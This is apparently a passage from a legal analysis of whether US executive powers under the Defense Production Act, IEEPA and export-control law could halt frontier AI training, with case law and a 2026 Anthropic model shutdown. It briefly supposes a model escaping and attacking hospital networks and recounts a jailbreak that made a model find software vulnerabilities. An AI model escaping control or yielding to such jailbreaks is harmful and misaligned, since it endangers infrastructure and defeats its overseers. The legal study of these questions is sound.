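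*Hawaii* also concerned foreigners abroad, who have no constitutional right to enter the country. American developers have constitutional rights that still apply when the government invokes national security. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered an order by President Barack Obama that made a Chinese-owned American company sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Without questioning Obama's judgment about the danger, the court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. A developer could ask for the same opportunity before a halt, though a court would probably allow the government to act first in a real emergency.

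### The exemptions and the two orders

The broad order would gain little from any of the three exemptions. The president's signature no longer seems to help. He could declare an emergency, but three justices have rejected an emergency exemption and none has endorsed one. National security is his best argument, but it may work for only some of the statutes he cites. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might exempt a rule about foreign investors or exports but apply the full doctrine to a ban on Americans training models in the United States, which is the part of the order the president needs most.

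The narrow order may not need an exemption, because it may not raise a major question. If it does raise one, the agency's chances depend on the statute it cites and on what happened in the incident. An agency that used an export law after a foreign government tried to steal a model would have a strong claim to Kavanaugh's exemption, at least for the targeted company. An agency that used a domestic production law after a domestic accident would have to argue that every serious danger to Americans is a matter of national security. That argument would face Gorsuch's objection about pandemics and power plants.

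The agency would have a better chance of winning deference on the facts. It could show a judge what the model had done and explain why 90 days would give investigators time to understand it. Its case would be weaker for the two developers that had no incident, unless it could show that their systems shared the same fault. A court can defer to an agency whose evidence is incomplete, but under the APA the agency still needs evidence about each company it stops.

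## The Defense Production Act as a power to stop work

Of the three old statutes, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is the natural choice for a halt inside the United States, because it requires neither a foreign interest nor an export. Title I lets the president tell American companies whose orders to fill first and how to use their materials and buildings. Presidents have mostly used the DPA to increase supplies of things such as weapons, vaccines or natural gas, whereas a president ordering a halt would use it to stop work.

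### In force until 11 December 2026

Title I has always had an expiry date. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The current renewal, a single sentence in a stopgap spending law, moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Both houses passed the law by large majorities, and it took effect in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

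An official could therefore use Title I on 5 December 2026 but might not be able to a week later. Most of the government's funding also runs out on 11 December, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that lawmakers expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. The last stopgap renewed the DPA, so the next one probably will too.

A 90-day halt order signed on 5 December 2026 would run until 5 March 2027, so it would depend on the renewal of Title I. If Title I lapsed, the Act would still protect contracts and other obligations that the government had already entered into. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not award new priority contracts but could arguably keep placing orders under existing ones. An order forbidding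 a company to use its own data center is not a contract, and the company would argue that the order ended when Title I lapsed.

A few sections never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. These include section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act, and section 708, which covers voluntary agreements among competitors.

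Congress may also narrow Title I in its next long-term renewal of the Act. In April 2026 a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This limit would be a small obstacle to halting superintelligence work, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a declaration.

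### What section 101 allows

Section 101 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) gives the president two powers. He may issue a priority order, which makes a company accept contracts he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" and perform them before its other work. He may also issue an allocation order, which allocates materials, services and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for the same purpose.

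Data centers count as facilities, which the Act defines to include all types of buildings except farms, places of worship and private homes. Chips count as materials, which include components and finished products.

The definition of national defense is also broad. According to Mehra (2025) in *Executive Orders on AI*, it includes military and energy production, homeland security, and the protection of critical infrastructure, meaning systems "whether physical or cyber-based" whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. Congress added critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a model had escaped and was disabling hospital networks, officials could reasonably describe stopping it as protecting infrastructure.

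Section 101(b) bars the president from using either power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he makes two findings. The first is that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense. The second is that the defense program cannot get what it needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause real hardship.

The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition of any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controls on the general distribution of materials, not for controls on facilities or services. An order about one data center would need neither finding, while a nationwide ban on using advanced chips for a certain kind of training would probably need both. The second finding would be very hard to make honestly, because it assumes that the defense program needs the chips.

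A person who willfully disobeys an order under Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The fine would be negligible for a leading AI developer, but the risk of prison would matter to its executives.

### Filling a developer's computers with government work

A president could try to stop a training run without mentioning it, by ordering so much computing time that none was left for the run. Suppose a model has attacked several hospitals, and officials want to search other hospitals' software for the same flaws. The Commerce Department runs the priority system for most industrial goods and services under 15 C.F.R. Part 700. The process would go roughly like this:

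1. The secretary of homeland security determines in writing that the search program is necessary or appropriate for national defense.
2. An agency with authority under the Act places a priority order for computing time, stating a rating and a delivery date.
3. The company accepts the order, unless the rules give it a ground for refusing.
4. The company postpones other work if it cannot meet the delivery date in any other way.

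A rated order binds the company that receives it, and that company must pass the rating on to any supplier it needs to fill the order. Customers whose own orders are delayed as a result have little recourse. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued over late jetliners, and the Fifth Circuit held that the manufacturer could defend itself by showing that it had put Vietnam War orders first.

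A priority order would not necessarily stop training, however, because it buys computing time without specifying which work the developer must displace. The developer could end free access to its chatbot, use the freed chips to fill the government's order, and continue training. The rules require a company to reschedule other work only when it could not otherwise deliver on time.

The developer might also have the right to refuse. Under Part 700, a supplier may reject a priority order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. Many developers sell access to their models but do not rent out their training clusters. A cloud company could not use this exception, because renting out computers is its business. The method would therefore work best when the developer trains on rented machines and the government sends its order to the cloud company.

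The rules also forbid an agency to order more than it needs or to request delivery earlier than necessary. An agency could therefore lawfully order the use of every chip in a large cluster for three months only if it needed that much computing. If officials' real aim was to crowd out the training run, challengers could use the argument that succeeded in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it was contrived.

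The government also pays for what it orders. At an assumed rate of $3 an hour for each chip, 100,000 chips would cost $648 million over 90 days. That is nearly two-thirds of the $1 billion that Congress set aside in 2025 for purchases under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration is already spending that money on a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants.

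A developer could evade the order easily and, for the most part, legally. It could save a partly trained model and resume the run on other machines, including machines abroad, where a priority rating has no legal force. This would not violate the order, which does not require the developer to stop training.

### Forbidding the use of chips or a data center

An allocation order could apply directly to the training run. Part 700 describes three kinds. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for government orders that have not yet arrived. An allotment caps how much of a resource may go to a particular use, so it could limit the number of chips in one run. A directive requires a company to do something or refrain from doing it.

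The regulation's examples of a directive include an instruction to "stop or reduce production of an item" and a ban on using selected materials, services or facilities. The Commerce Department therefore already interprets its allocation power to include stopping activity. It adopted these rules in 2014 for reasons unrelated to AI, so a developer could not dismiss them as an excuse invented for the case.

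The same regulation restricts when the department may use the power. An official who wanted to forbid a training run would have to take these steps:

1. Obtain the same kind of written determination that a defense program needs the action.
2. Show that priority orders would not do, either because supplies are too short to meet defense needs or because priority orders would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time.
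3. Write a plan that identifies the resource, explains the problem and considers the effect on the civilian market.
4. Issue a signed order that names the company, describes what it must do or stop doing, and gives start and end dates.
5. Ask the president for the two findings in section 101(b) if the order would control the general distribution of chips.

A halt would probably fail at the second step because the department's rule treats allocation as a remedy for shortage, and officials stopping a dangerous run would not be facing one. They could claim a shortage of safe computing capacity or secure networks, but a judge would likely find this strained. The department could amend the rule, and the DPA gives it more procedural freedom than most agencies have. Until it did, a court would normally hold it to the existing rule.

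Under the regulation, the department will also spread allocations fairly among suppliers and will not make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. This rule was presumably meant for steel mills and chemical plants, but an order that stopped three developers while their rivals kept training would be open to challenge under it.

A company named in an allocation order must accept and follow it. The department could send one order to the developer and another to the owner of the data center. The owner would have good reason to comply, because section 707 shields a company from damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company that cut off a developer could therefore cite the order as a defense in a lawsuit for breach of contract.

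Evading this kind of order would take more effort. If the order named a building, the developer could move the run to another one. If it named the run, the developer could start a similar project under a new name, or say it was only adjusting a finished model, not training a new one. Officials could address this by having the order cover any further training of the model and its copies on any computer the company controls in the United States. But the more the order focused on the model, the less it would look like an allocation of facilities. Mark and Scher accept that advanced chips may be scarce but point out that model weights are software, which anyone can copy at will.

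### Whether "allocate" can mean "stop"

If the department amended its regulation, the remaining dispute would be over the statute, and the government has a plausible argument from its text. Section 101 lets the president allocate facilities "upon such conditions" as he chooses. Allowing a data center to serve hospitals but not to train a particular model is an ordinary kind of condition. The phrase "to such extent" could arguably include an extent of zero for a single use. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, writes that the Act "seems to contemplate fairly heavy-handed economic control", as one would expect of a wartime measure.

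History also supports this reading. According to Mehra, Title I imitated the Second War Powers Act of 1942, which let the president allocate materials and facilities "upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. In October 1942 the War Production Board used its wartime powers to order most American gold mines to close, hoping that the miners and their equipment would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. The mine owners later sued for compensation and lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). The case concerned payment, so it is weak authority on what "allocate" means, but it shows that officials used this family of statutes to close an industry eight years before Congress passed the DPA.

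The 1942 law applied only when defense needs would cause a shortage. Congress left that condition out of section 101 in 1950. A government lawyer would argue that the omission was deliberate, because Congress had included the condition in the earlier law.

In October 1950, less than two months after the Act passed, the National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, used it to ban anyone from starting construction of buildings for amusement, such as bowling alleys and racetracks. Other orders limited how much aluminum and copper manufacturers could use in civilian goods. These orders show how officials understood the Act when it was new, so they help the government's case more than any interpretation a department might write in 2027.

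The developers' best reply is that each of these orders prohibited one use of a scarce resource so that someone else could use it. Closing the gold mines freed miners for copper, and banning new bowling alleys saved steel for factories and weapons. Likewise, in April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval, so that American hospitals could have them. By contrast, a halt on superintelligence work would leave the chips idle or free them for work the government did not need.

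To "allocate" something seems naturally to mean deciding who gets it, which can include denying it to one person so that another can have it. A parent allocates the last of the milk by telling one child to leave it for the baby, but not by pouring it down the sink because it has gone bad, however sensible that is. The words "upon such conditions" describe how the president may allocate, and do not obviously let him do things that are not allocation.

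Congress's later changes to the Act also favor the developers. In 1953 it added the limit on controlling civilian markets, so the Korean War restrictions on metals relied on a broader power than today's. That year it also let four of the Act's original titles expire, and with them the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A judge might hesitate to read the remaining titles as allowing the government to make a company's most valuable property useless to it.

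### The supply objection

Mehra's paper and *Governing AI R&D* by Mark and Scher, both published in 2025, argue that the whole Act exists to secure supply. Their agreement is significant because they have different policy aims. Mehra, a law student writing for a free-market research center, worries that regulation will make the United States lose a technology race with China. Mark and Scher want the government to restrict dangerous AI, so they would have had good reason to welcome a statute that already allowed it.

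Mehra starts with the Act's declaration of policy, which refers to ensuring "the adequacy of productive capacity and supply", and with its structure. Under Title I, defense contracts take priority over other orders, and under Title III, the government pays companies to expand production. Mehra then reviews 70 years of practice, in which Presidents Truman and Eisenhower enlarged the industrial base, Gerald Ford sped up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and Donald Trump had General Motors make ventilators. Mehra argues that AI is not in short supply.

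Mark and Scher concede that a generous reading of Title I might let the government tell cloud companies to give priority to customers it has vetted, or to refuse the others. But they think Title I is meant to secure resources for defense, not to restrict access to them. They also think the Act prepares for acute emergencies, so a president who used it to prevent a danger that had not yet arrived would be stretching it.

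A statement of purpose cannot override clear operative words, and the gold mine and bowling alley orders show that securing supply for one user often means cutting off another. The Act may therefore still let officials stop private work, but the objection suggests that stopping it should free resources for a defense program.

Mehra objects even to some uses of the Act that increased supply. In Mehra's view, Trump's 2020 order to keep meat plants open and President Biden's 2022 order on baby formula went too far, because other food was available and neither shortage threatened the whole country. No court struck those orders down, so they show that presidents have read the Act more broadly than its critics do.

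The government has treated the Act as a way to obtain AI. In February 2026, before it excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, the Department of War threatened to use the DPA to make the company provide Claude without its contractual restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the department was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to national security. Developers challenging a halt could cite the episode as evidence of how officials understood the Act before they needed it to justify a halt.

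### The information power and the 2023 AI order

A president has already used the DPA to regulate AI once, though not to stop work. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records from any person, and inspect premises, as needed to administer the Act or to study the industrial base. Biden relied on that section in Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required companies building the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the models did in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

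Mehra argued that this exceeded the Act. Section 705 lets officials collect information to carry out the Act, but Mehra thought the order collected it to prepare future regulation, with aims such as fairness and labeling that had little to do with defense. The argument is stronger against those aims than against reports on cyberattacks or stolen model weights. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any court had ruled on it.

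Section 705 would be useful to an official planning a halt mainly before the order is issued. The agency could use it to obtain the logs and test results that show what a model did, which it would need as evidence to defend an order later. Section 705 would not let the agency make a developer wait while officials read those records. As Mark and Scher observe, making companies report large training runs does not restrict the training or the release of a model.

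### A joint pause under section 708

Developers might be willing to pause if their rivals did the same. But competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, and section 708 offers them a defense. It works as follows:

1. The president finds that the country's defense, or its programs for preparing that defense, may face a direct threat.
2. Officials consult the companies under published rules, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission taking part.
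3. The attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The government publishes the agreement, which lasts for up to five years unless officials renew it.

If a company is later sued under antitrust law, it can then argue in its defense that it was carrying out the agreement. It loses this defense if its purpose was to violate that law.

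Trump made a finding of this kind on 11 June 2026, in a memorandum to Secretary Pete Hegseth about munitions and supply chains. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes the memorandum. A president could write a finding about AI just as easily.

The supply objection is weaker against a voluntary agreement under section 708. Older versions of the section referred to expanding productive capacity and supply, but the current text requires only that an agreement "help provide for the national defense". An agreement to pause work while repairing a flaw that lets models attack infrastructure could plausibly meet that standard. Because no company has to join, nobody could complain that the president had forced an industry to close.

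The agreement's main weakness is that a developer could decline to sign it, or sign and then leave when it fell behind. If one of the leading companies stayed out, the others would be giving it a head start. The defense covers only American antitrust law, so the companies might still have to answer to competition authorities abroad. Officials who threatened a company until it signed would invite the argument that the agreement was a compulsory order issued without legal authority.

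Section 708 has the advantage that it would survive a lapse on 11 December. A president who wanted a short pause and had reason to think the companies would cooperate should probably try section 708 before issuing an allocation order.

### How the two orders fare

The narrow order would be a directive. It meets some of the DPA's requirements because it has an end date, responds to a documented incident, and does not control the general distribution of chips. Mehra would require any AI order under the Act to have a concrete connection to defense, a specific threat, and measures tied to tangible defense needs. The incident is a specific threat, and it also provides the connection to defense if the model endangered infrastructure. The order has trouble meeting the last requirement, because idle computers do not serve a tangible defense need.

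Under the current Part 700, the order would probably fail because there is no shortage. If Commerce amended the rule, the outcome would depend on whether a judge thought that allocating a facility could mean leaving it empty. The government could make a respectable argument from the text and early practice, but the developers' reading seems better, which is enough for them to win after *Loper Bright*.

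The agency could improve its chances by diverting the data center's machines for 90 days to investigating the escaped model and testing defenses against it, instead of ordering the developer to leave them idle. The training run would stop because the government was using the computers, and the order would have a beneficiary, as the wartime orders did. Officials would have to want the computing for that purpose and actually use it. They could justify the diversion much more easily for the company that had the incident than for the other two.

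The DPA gives the broad order almost no support. A nationwide ban on using chips for superintelligence training would probably control their general distribution, so section 101(b) would require the president to find that the defense program needed the chips and could not get enough of them. A ban "until further notice" would conflict with Commerce's rule that an allocation order have an end date. The president could avoid that rule by signing the order himself, but he would still have to satisfy section 101(b). Such a ban would also surely need clear authorization, which the word "allocate" does not provide.

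## Emergency economic powers and the requirement of a foreign interest

The DPA's main weakness as a basis for a halt is that "allocate" does not naturally mean "stop". IEEPA avoids this problem because it lets the president "prohibit" transactions. Its penalties are also much heavier than the DPA's, with up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a willful violation. But Congress wrote IEEPA for foreign threats and property with a foreign connection, and an American company training a model on its own computers may involve neither.

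### The conditions for using the Act

Under the text in the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, a president who wanted to stop a training run would have to satisfy these conditions:

1. He declares a national emergency.
2. The emergency concerns an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and all or a substantial part of the threat comes from outside the United States.
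3. The order deals with that threat. He may not use the powers "for any other purpose", and a new threat requires a new declaration.
4. The order applies to property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".
5. The order stays clear of the Act's exemptions, which cover personal communications, humanitarian donations, informational materials and travel.

A president can easily declare an emergency, and challengers often don't contest the declaration. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, a 2020 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, users sued over that year's ban on the Chinese app WeChat but did not contest the emergency behind it.

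Showing that the threat comes from abroad is harder. A foreign intelligence service's attempt to steal a model would qualify, and a foreign group's use of an American model to attack power stations probably would too. A model that escaped from a Texas data center because an engineer misconfigured a test would not, since both the model and the mistake are American. The government could argue that the escaped model would soon be attacking from servers overseas, but the Act's test is where a threat has its source, which would still be the United States.

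The president must also immediately report to Congress why he believes the threat has a foreign source. If that explanation were weak, developers would quote it in court.

### Why the tariff ruling does not settle the matter

Section 1702 lets the president investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property with a foreign interest, including its acquisition, transfer and "use". If a foreign company has an interest in a data center, the Act therefore appears to let the president prohibit an American developer from using it. This wording describes a halt much more directly than anything in Title I of the DPA does.

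The Supreme Court's tariff ruling does not bar a halt under IEEPA. Six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and a halt is not a tax. The majority gave "prohibiting transactions" as an example of what IEEPA's verbs allow, citing a 2001 order blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and a 1995 order against dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. It placed tariffs outside the range of powers from "compel" to "prohibit", whereas a halt is at the "prohibit" end. Justice Gorsuch, who wanted clearer authorization than any other justice, accepted that IEEPA lets a president "nullify," "prevent" and "void" imports.

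Two other passages in the ruling would help the developers. The majority described each verb as a way of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer training a model in Texas is not a foreign actor, and training is not obviously foreign commerce. The majority also observed that IEEPA lacks the sweeping language of a trade law that lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. The DPA has such language. Under IEEPA, a judge would have less reason to let the president decide for himself whether a foreign connection is close enough.

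### Finding a foreign interest in an American training run

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most American sanctions, defines property broadly. The definition includes stocks, mortgages, leases, patents, services and contracts "of any nature whatsoever", and covers interests that are "present, future, or contingent". A government lawyer would use it to look for a foreign interest in four places.

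| Possible link | Argument for a foreign interest | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | A foreign fund owns shares in the developer | A shareholder owns shares, not the company's computers or models |
| Customers | A foreign company has paid in advance for access to the next model | The developer can cancel the contract and refund the money |
| Chips and data centers | A foreign company owns the building, leases out the chips or holds a mortgage on them | A foreign chipmaker normally has no interest in chips it has already sold |
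| Staff | Foreign researchers hold stock options | Working on a model does not make an employee its part-owner |

The link would be strongest if the foreigner with the interest were also the source of the danger. Suppose a developer trains its next model in a data center owned by a foreign state's investment fund, and people at the fund help that state's intelligence service try to steal the weights. The president declares an emergency over the theft of American AI systems and bars anyone from training the model in the building. The order would resemble an ordinary sanctions order, and a court would probably uphold it.

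The government could also point out that courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit allowed OFAC to freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The charity was an American corporation and legally owned the money, but the court found a sufficient foreign interest because the charity held the money for the benefit of people abroad.

Suppose instead that the fund owns 2% of the developer's shares and has done nothing wrong. The government would say that "any interest" means any interest, however small. That reading would let a president who had declared a suitable emergency close almost any large American company, because foreigners can buy shares in most of them, including Anthropic since November 2026. The requirement of a foreign interest would then exclude very little. The tariff majority rejected a broad reading of "regulate"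 partly because it would make the other eight verbs "simply wasted ink", and developers would make the same objection here.

The small shareholding is also unrelated to the danger. IEEPA does not expressly require a connection between the foreign interest and the threat, but it allows the president to act only to deal with the threat. Stopping a company because a foreign pension fund invested in it would use the fund as an excuse to reach the company. In the older uses of the Act that *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* describes, such as George H.W. Bush's embargo on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, the government restricted the property of the foreigners whose behavior it wanted to change.

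A developer could remove many of its foreign links, for example by refunding foreign customers or moving a training run from a foreign landlord's building to machines it owns. A listed company could not easily remove its foreign shareholders, but they are among the weakest of these links. IEEPA is therefore better suited to cutting an American developer off from foreign money and customers than to stopping its research.

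### The TikTok and WeChat injunctions

A real foreign interest is not always enough for an order to survive in court. In August 2020, Trump used IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat. The foreign interest was clear because the apps' owners, ByteDance and Tencent, are Chinese, yet federal courts in California, Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C. blocked the bans before they took full effect.

The TikTok cases depended on two of the Act's exemptions. One bars the president from regulating, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added that limit in 1988, after officials had seized magazines from embargoed countries, and extended it to any format in 1994. The other protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value. The Commerce Department had banned app stores from offering TikTok and internet companies from hosting it,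 but had not banned anyone from posting videos. It argued that it was regulating only deals between businesses.

According to the American Society of International Law's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the ban because it would stop TikTok from working as a place where Americans exchange informational materials.

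Judge Carl Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reached the same result in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), using a test more favorable to the government. He determined what officials were trying to control from the documents they wrote when they made the decision. In those documents, officials identified two dangers, the flow of American users' data to China and the spread of Chinese propaganda. Because the Commerce Department described the data as including text, images, video and audio, he concluded that the ban was aimed at information.

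Nichols illustrated the test with the *New York Times*. The government might be able to shut the newspaper for smuggling drugs along with its papers, even though this would also stop the news. But it could not shut the newspaper to keep out Russian propaganda, even by forbidding ink suppliers and banks to deal with it. Nichols relied on *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a businessman wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. The businessman lost because the government had restricted travel to deprive Cuba of hard currency, and the effect on posters was incidental.

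Nichols also found that the Commerce Department had probably violated the APA. ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business, which could have removed the danger, but the department had not considered imposing the ban only if the sale failed. An agency that halted a training run because of a foreign investor would have to explain why it had not required the investor to sell its stake instead.

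Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban on different grounds, finding that the app's users had raised serious free-speech questions under the First Amendment. About 19 million people in the United States used WeChat regularly, and many Chinese speakers had no practical substitute. According to WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020), she accepted that the government's security interest was significant but called its evidence scant.

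All of these were preliminary rulings by trial judges. President Biden revoked both bans in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided whether they were lawful.

### Tornado Cash and software that nobody can own

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit had to decide whether software can be property under IEEPA. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on a public cryptocurrency network that pools many users' deposits so that outsiders cannot easily tell who sent money to whom. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. OFAC prohibited dealings with it in 2022, and six users sued.

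Some of the programs were "immutable" because their developers had held an online ceremony in 2020, with more than 1,100 participants, that permanently removed anyone's ability to change or delete them. Judge Don Willett wrote that property, in its ordinary sense, is something a person can own, and that an owner can normally exclude others from it. Because nobody could exclude anyone from the immutable programs, they were not property and OFAC could not block them.

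Following *Loper Bright*, Willett gave OFAC's definition no special weight. He relied on dictionaries from around 1977 and added that everything on OFAC's own list could be owned. He rejected the trial court's comparison of the programs to a vending machine because a vending machine's owner can unplug it. He acknowledged that the result left a gap in the government's power over harmful technology, but said it was up to Congress to fill it. Because the programs were not property, he did not decide what counts as an "interest". A court hearing a challenge to an AI halt might therefore have to decide that question with little guidance from *Van Loon*.

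### Hosted models and published weights

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet. *Van Loon* would not help the developer, because the developer can change the model, refuse customers or switch it off. *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, by the law firm BCLP, also suggests that the ruling would not protect networks whose operators keep some control. A hosted model is almost certainly property, so the dispute would be about whether a foreigner has an interest in it.

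The information exemption would matter more, but mainly after training. An unfinished model has no users abroad, so an order that stopped only training would be hard to describe as a ban on exporting information. A finished chatbot exchanges text and images with people in other countries. Under Beetlestone's approach, shutting it down would raise the same problem as shutting down TikTok. Under Nichols's, the result would depend on the government's reasons. An order meant to stop a model from breaking into hospital networks would burden its users' conversations only incidentally. An order whose stated purpose was to stop the chatbot from spreading propaganda would probably fail.

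The First Amendment argument from the WeChat case would also be stronger against an order that took away a chatbot people already used than against one that delayed the next version.

Published weights, which anyone can download, are harder for the government to control under IEEPA. The Act exempts exports of information, and if weights count as information, an order to keep them from foreigners would have the stated goal of stopping an exempt export. The government would argue that weights are closer to a machine part than to the films, posters and news feeds the Act lists as examples. Developers would answer that the list also includes CD-ROMs, which often held software, and that the exemption applies "regardless of format". Both readings are plausible, and the TikTok rulings do not settle which is correct. The government would also have a second argument, because the exemption does not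 cover some exports that other laws already control. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues more generally that recent rulings leave the government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

*Van Loon* adds a further difficulty once the file is public, because the developer cannot recall it or stop others from using it, much as nobody could stop the Tornado Cash programs. The comparison is imperfect, since each copy of the weights is on a particular computer whose owner can delete it, and the developer may still hold legal rights in the model. The government could therefore act against a foreign company's server that held a copy, but it would have more trouble treating every copy in the world as one piece of property with a foreign owner. Even if it won that argument, the copies would still exist, just as Tornado Cash's immutable programs kept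 running throughout the sanctions.

### Testing the two orders

Before an agency could issue the narrow order under IEEPA, the president would have to declare an emergency and delegate his powers to it. The order's chances would then depend on the incident. If foreign spies had tried to steal a model from a foreign-owned data center, the agency could use the power to "block during the pendency of an investigation", which suits a 90-day order. It could also show the judge classified evidence privately. But those facts would justify stopping only the run in that data center. For the other two developers, the agency would need evidence of the same foreign threat and a foreign interest in each company's property. If the incident was a purely domestic accident, the order would fail for all three, because the threat would not come from abroad.

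IEEPA would not authorize the broad order's ban on all superintelligence training. The president could argue that other countries' race to build superintelligence is a foreign threat, and he might be right, but stopping American developers would not obviously deal with it. The order would also cover training runs in which no foreigner has any interest, and the Act gives him no power over those. A court would probably apply the major questions doctrine to a claim that a few foreign shareholders let him close a domestic industry, and the Act's phrase "any interest" does not clearly authorize him to do that.

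Courts might uphold a narrower order that prohibited foreigners from investing in superintelligence projects and barred American developers from renting foreign-owned data centers for them. The president would need evidence that foreign governments were using such deals to gain control of dangerous systems. The order would not stop a developer with enough American money and chips, but it could slow one that depended on foreign capital.

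## Export controls and the June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department, acting under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), caused two Anthropic models to be taken offline. This is the closest real case to an executive halt on superintelligence work, although it concerned finished models and not the training of new ones. No president has used the DPA or IEEPA to take an American company's AI model offline. No court ruled on whether the department had acted lawfully.

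### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to send either model abroad, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person anywhere, including the company's foreign employees in the United States. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, violations carried criminal and civil penalties, and the requirement would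 last until the department revised or withdrew it.

Lutnick did not order Anthropic to switch the models off, and Americans could still legally use them. But the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access.

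On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. On 30 June, he withdrew the remaining controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quoted him as citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

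### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards) and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the administration's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the department turned to export controls as a last resort. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

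Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that he added that another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does the technical assessments.

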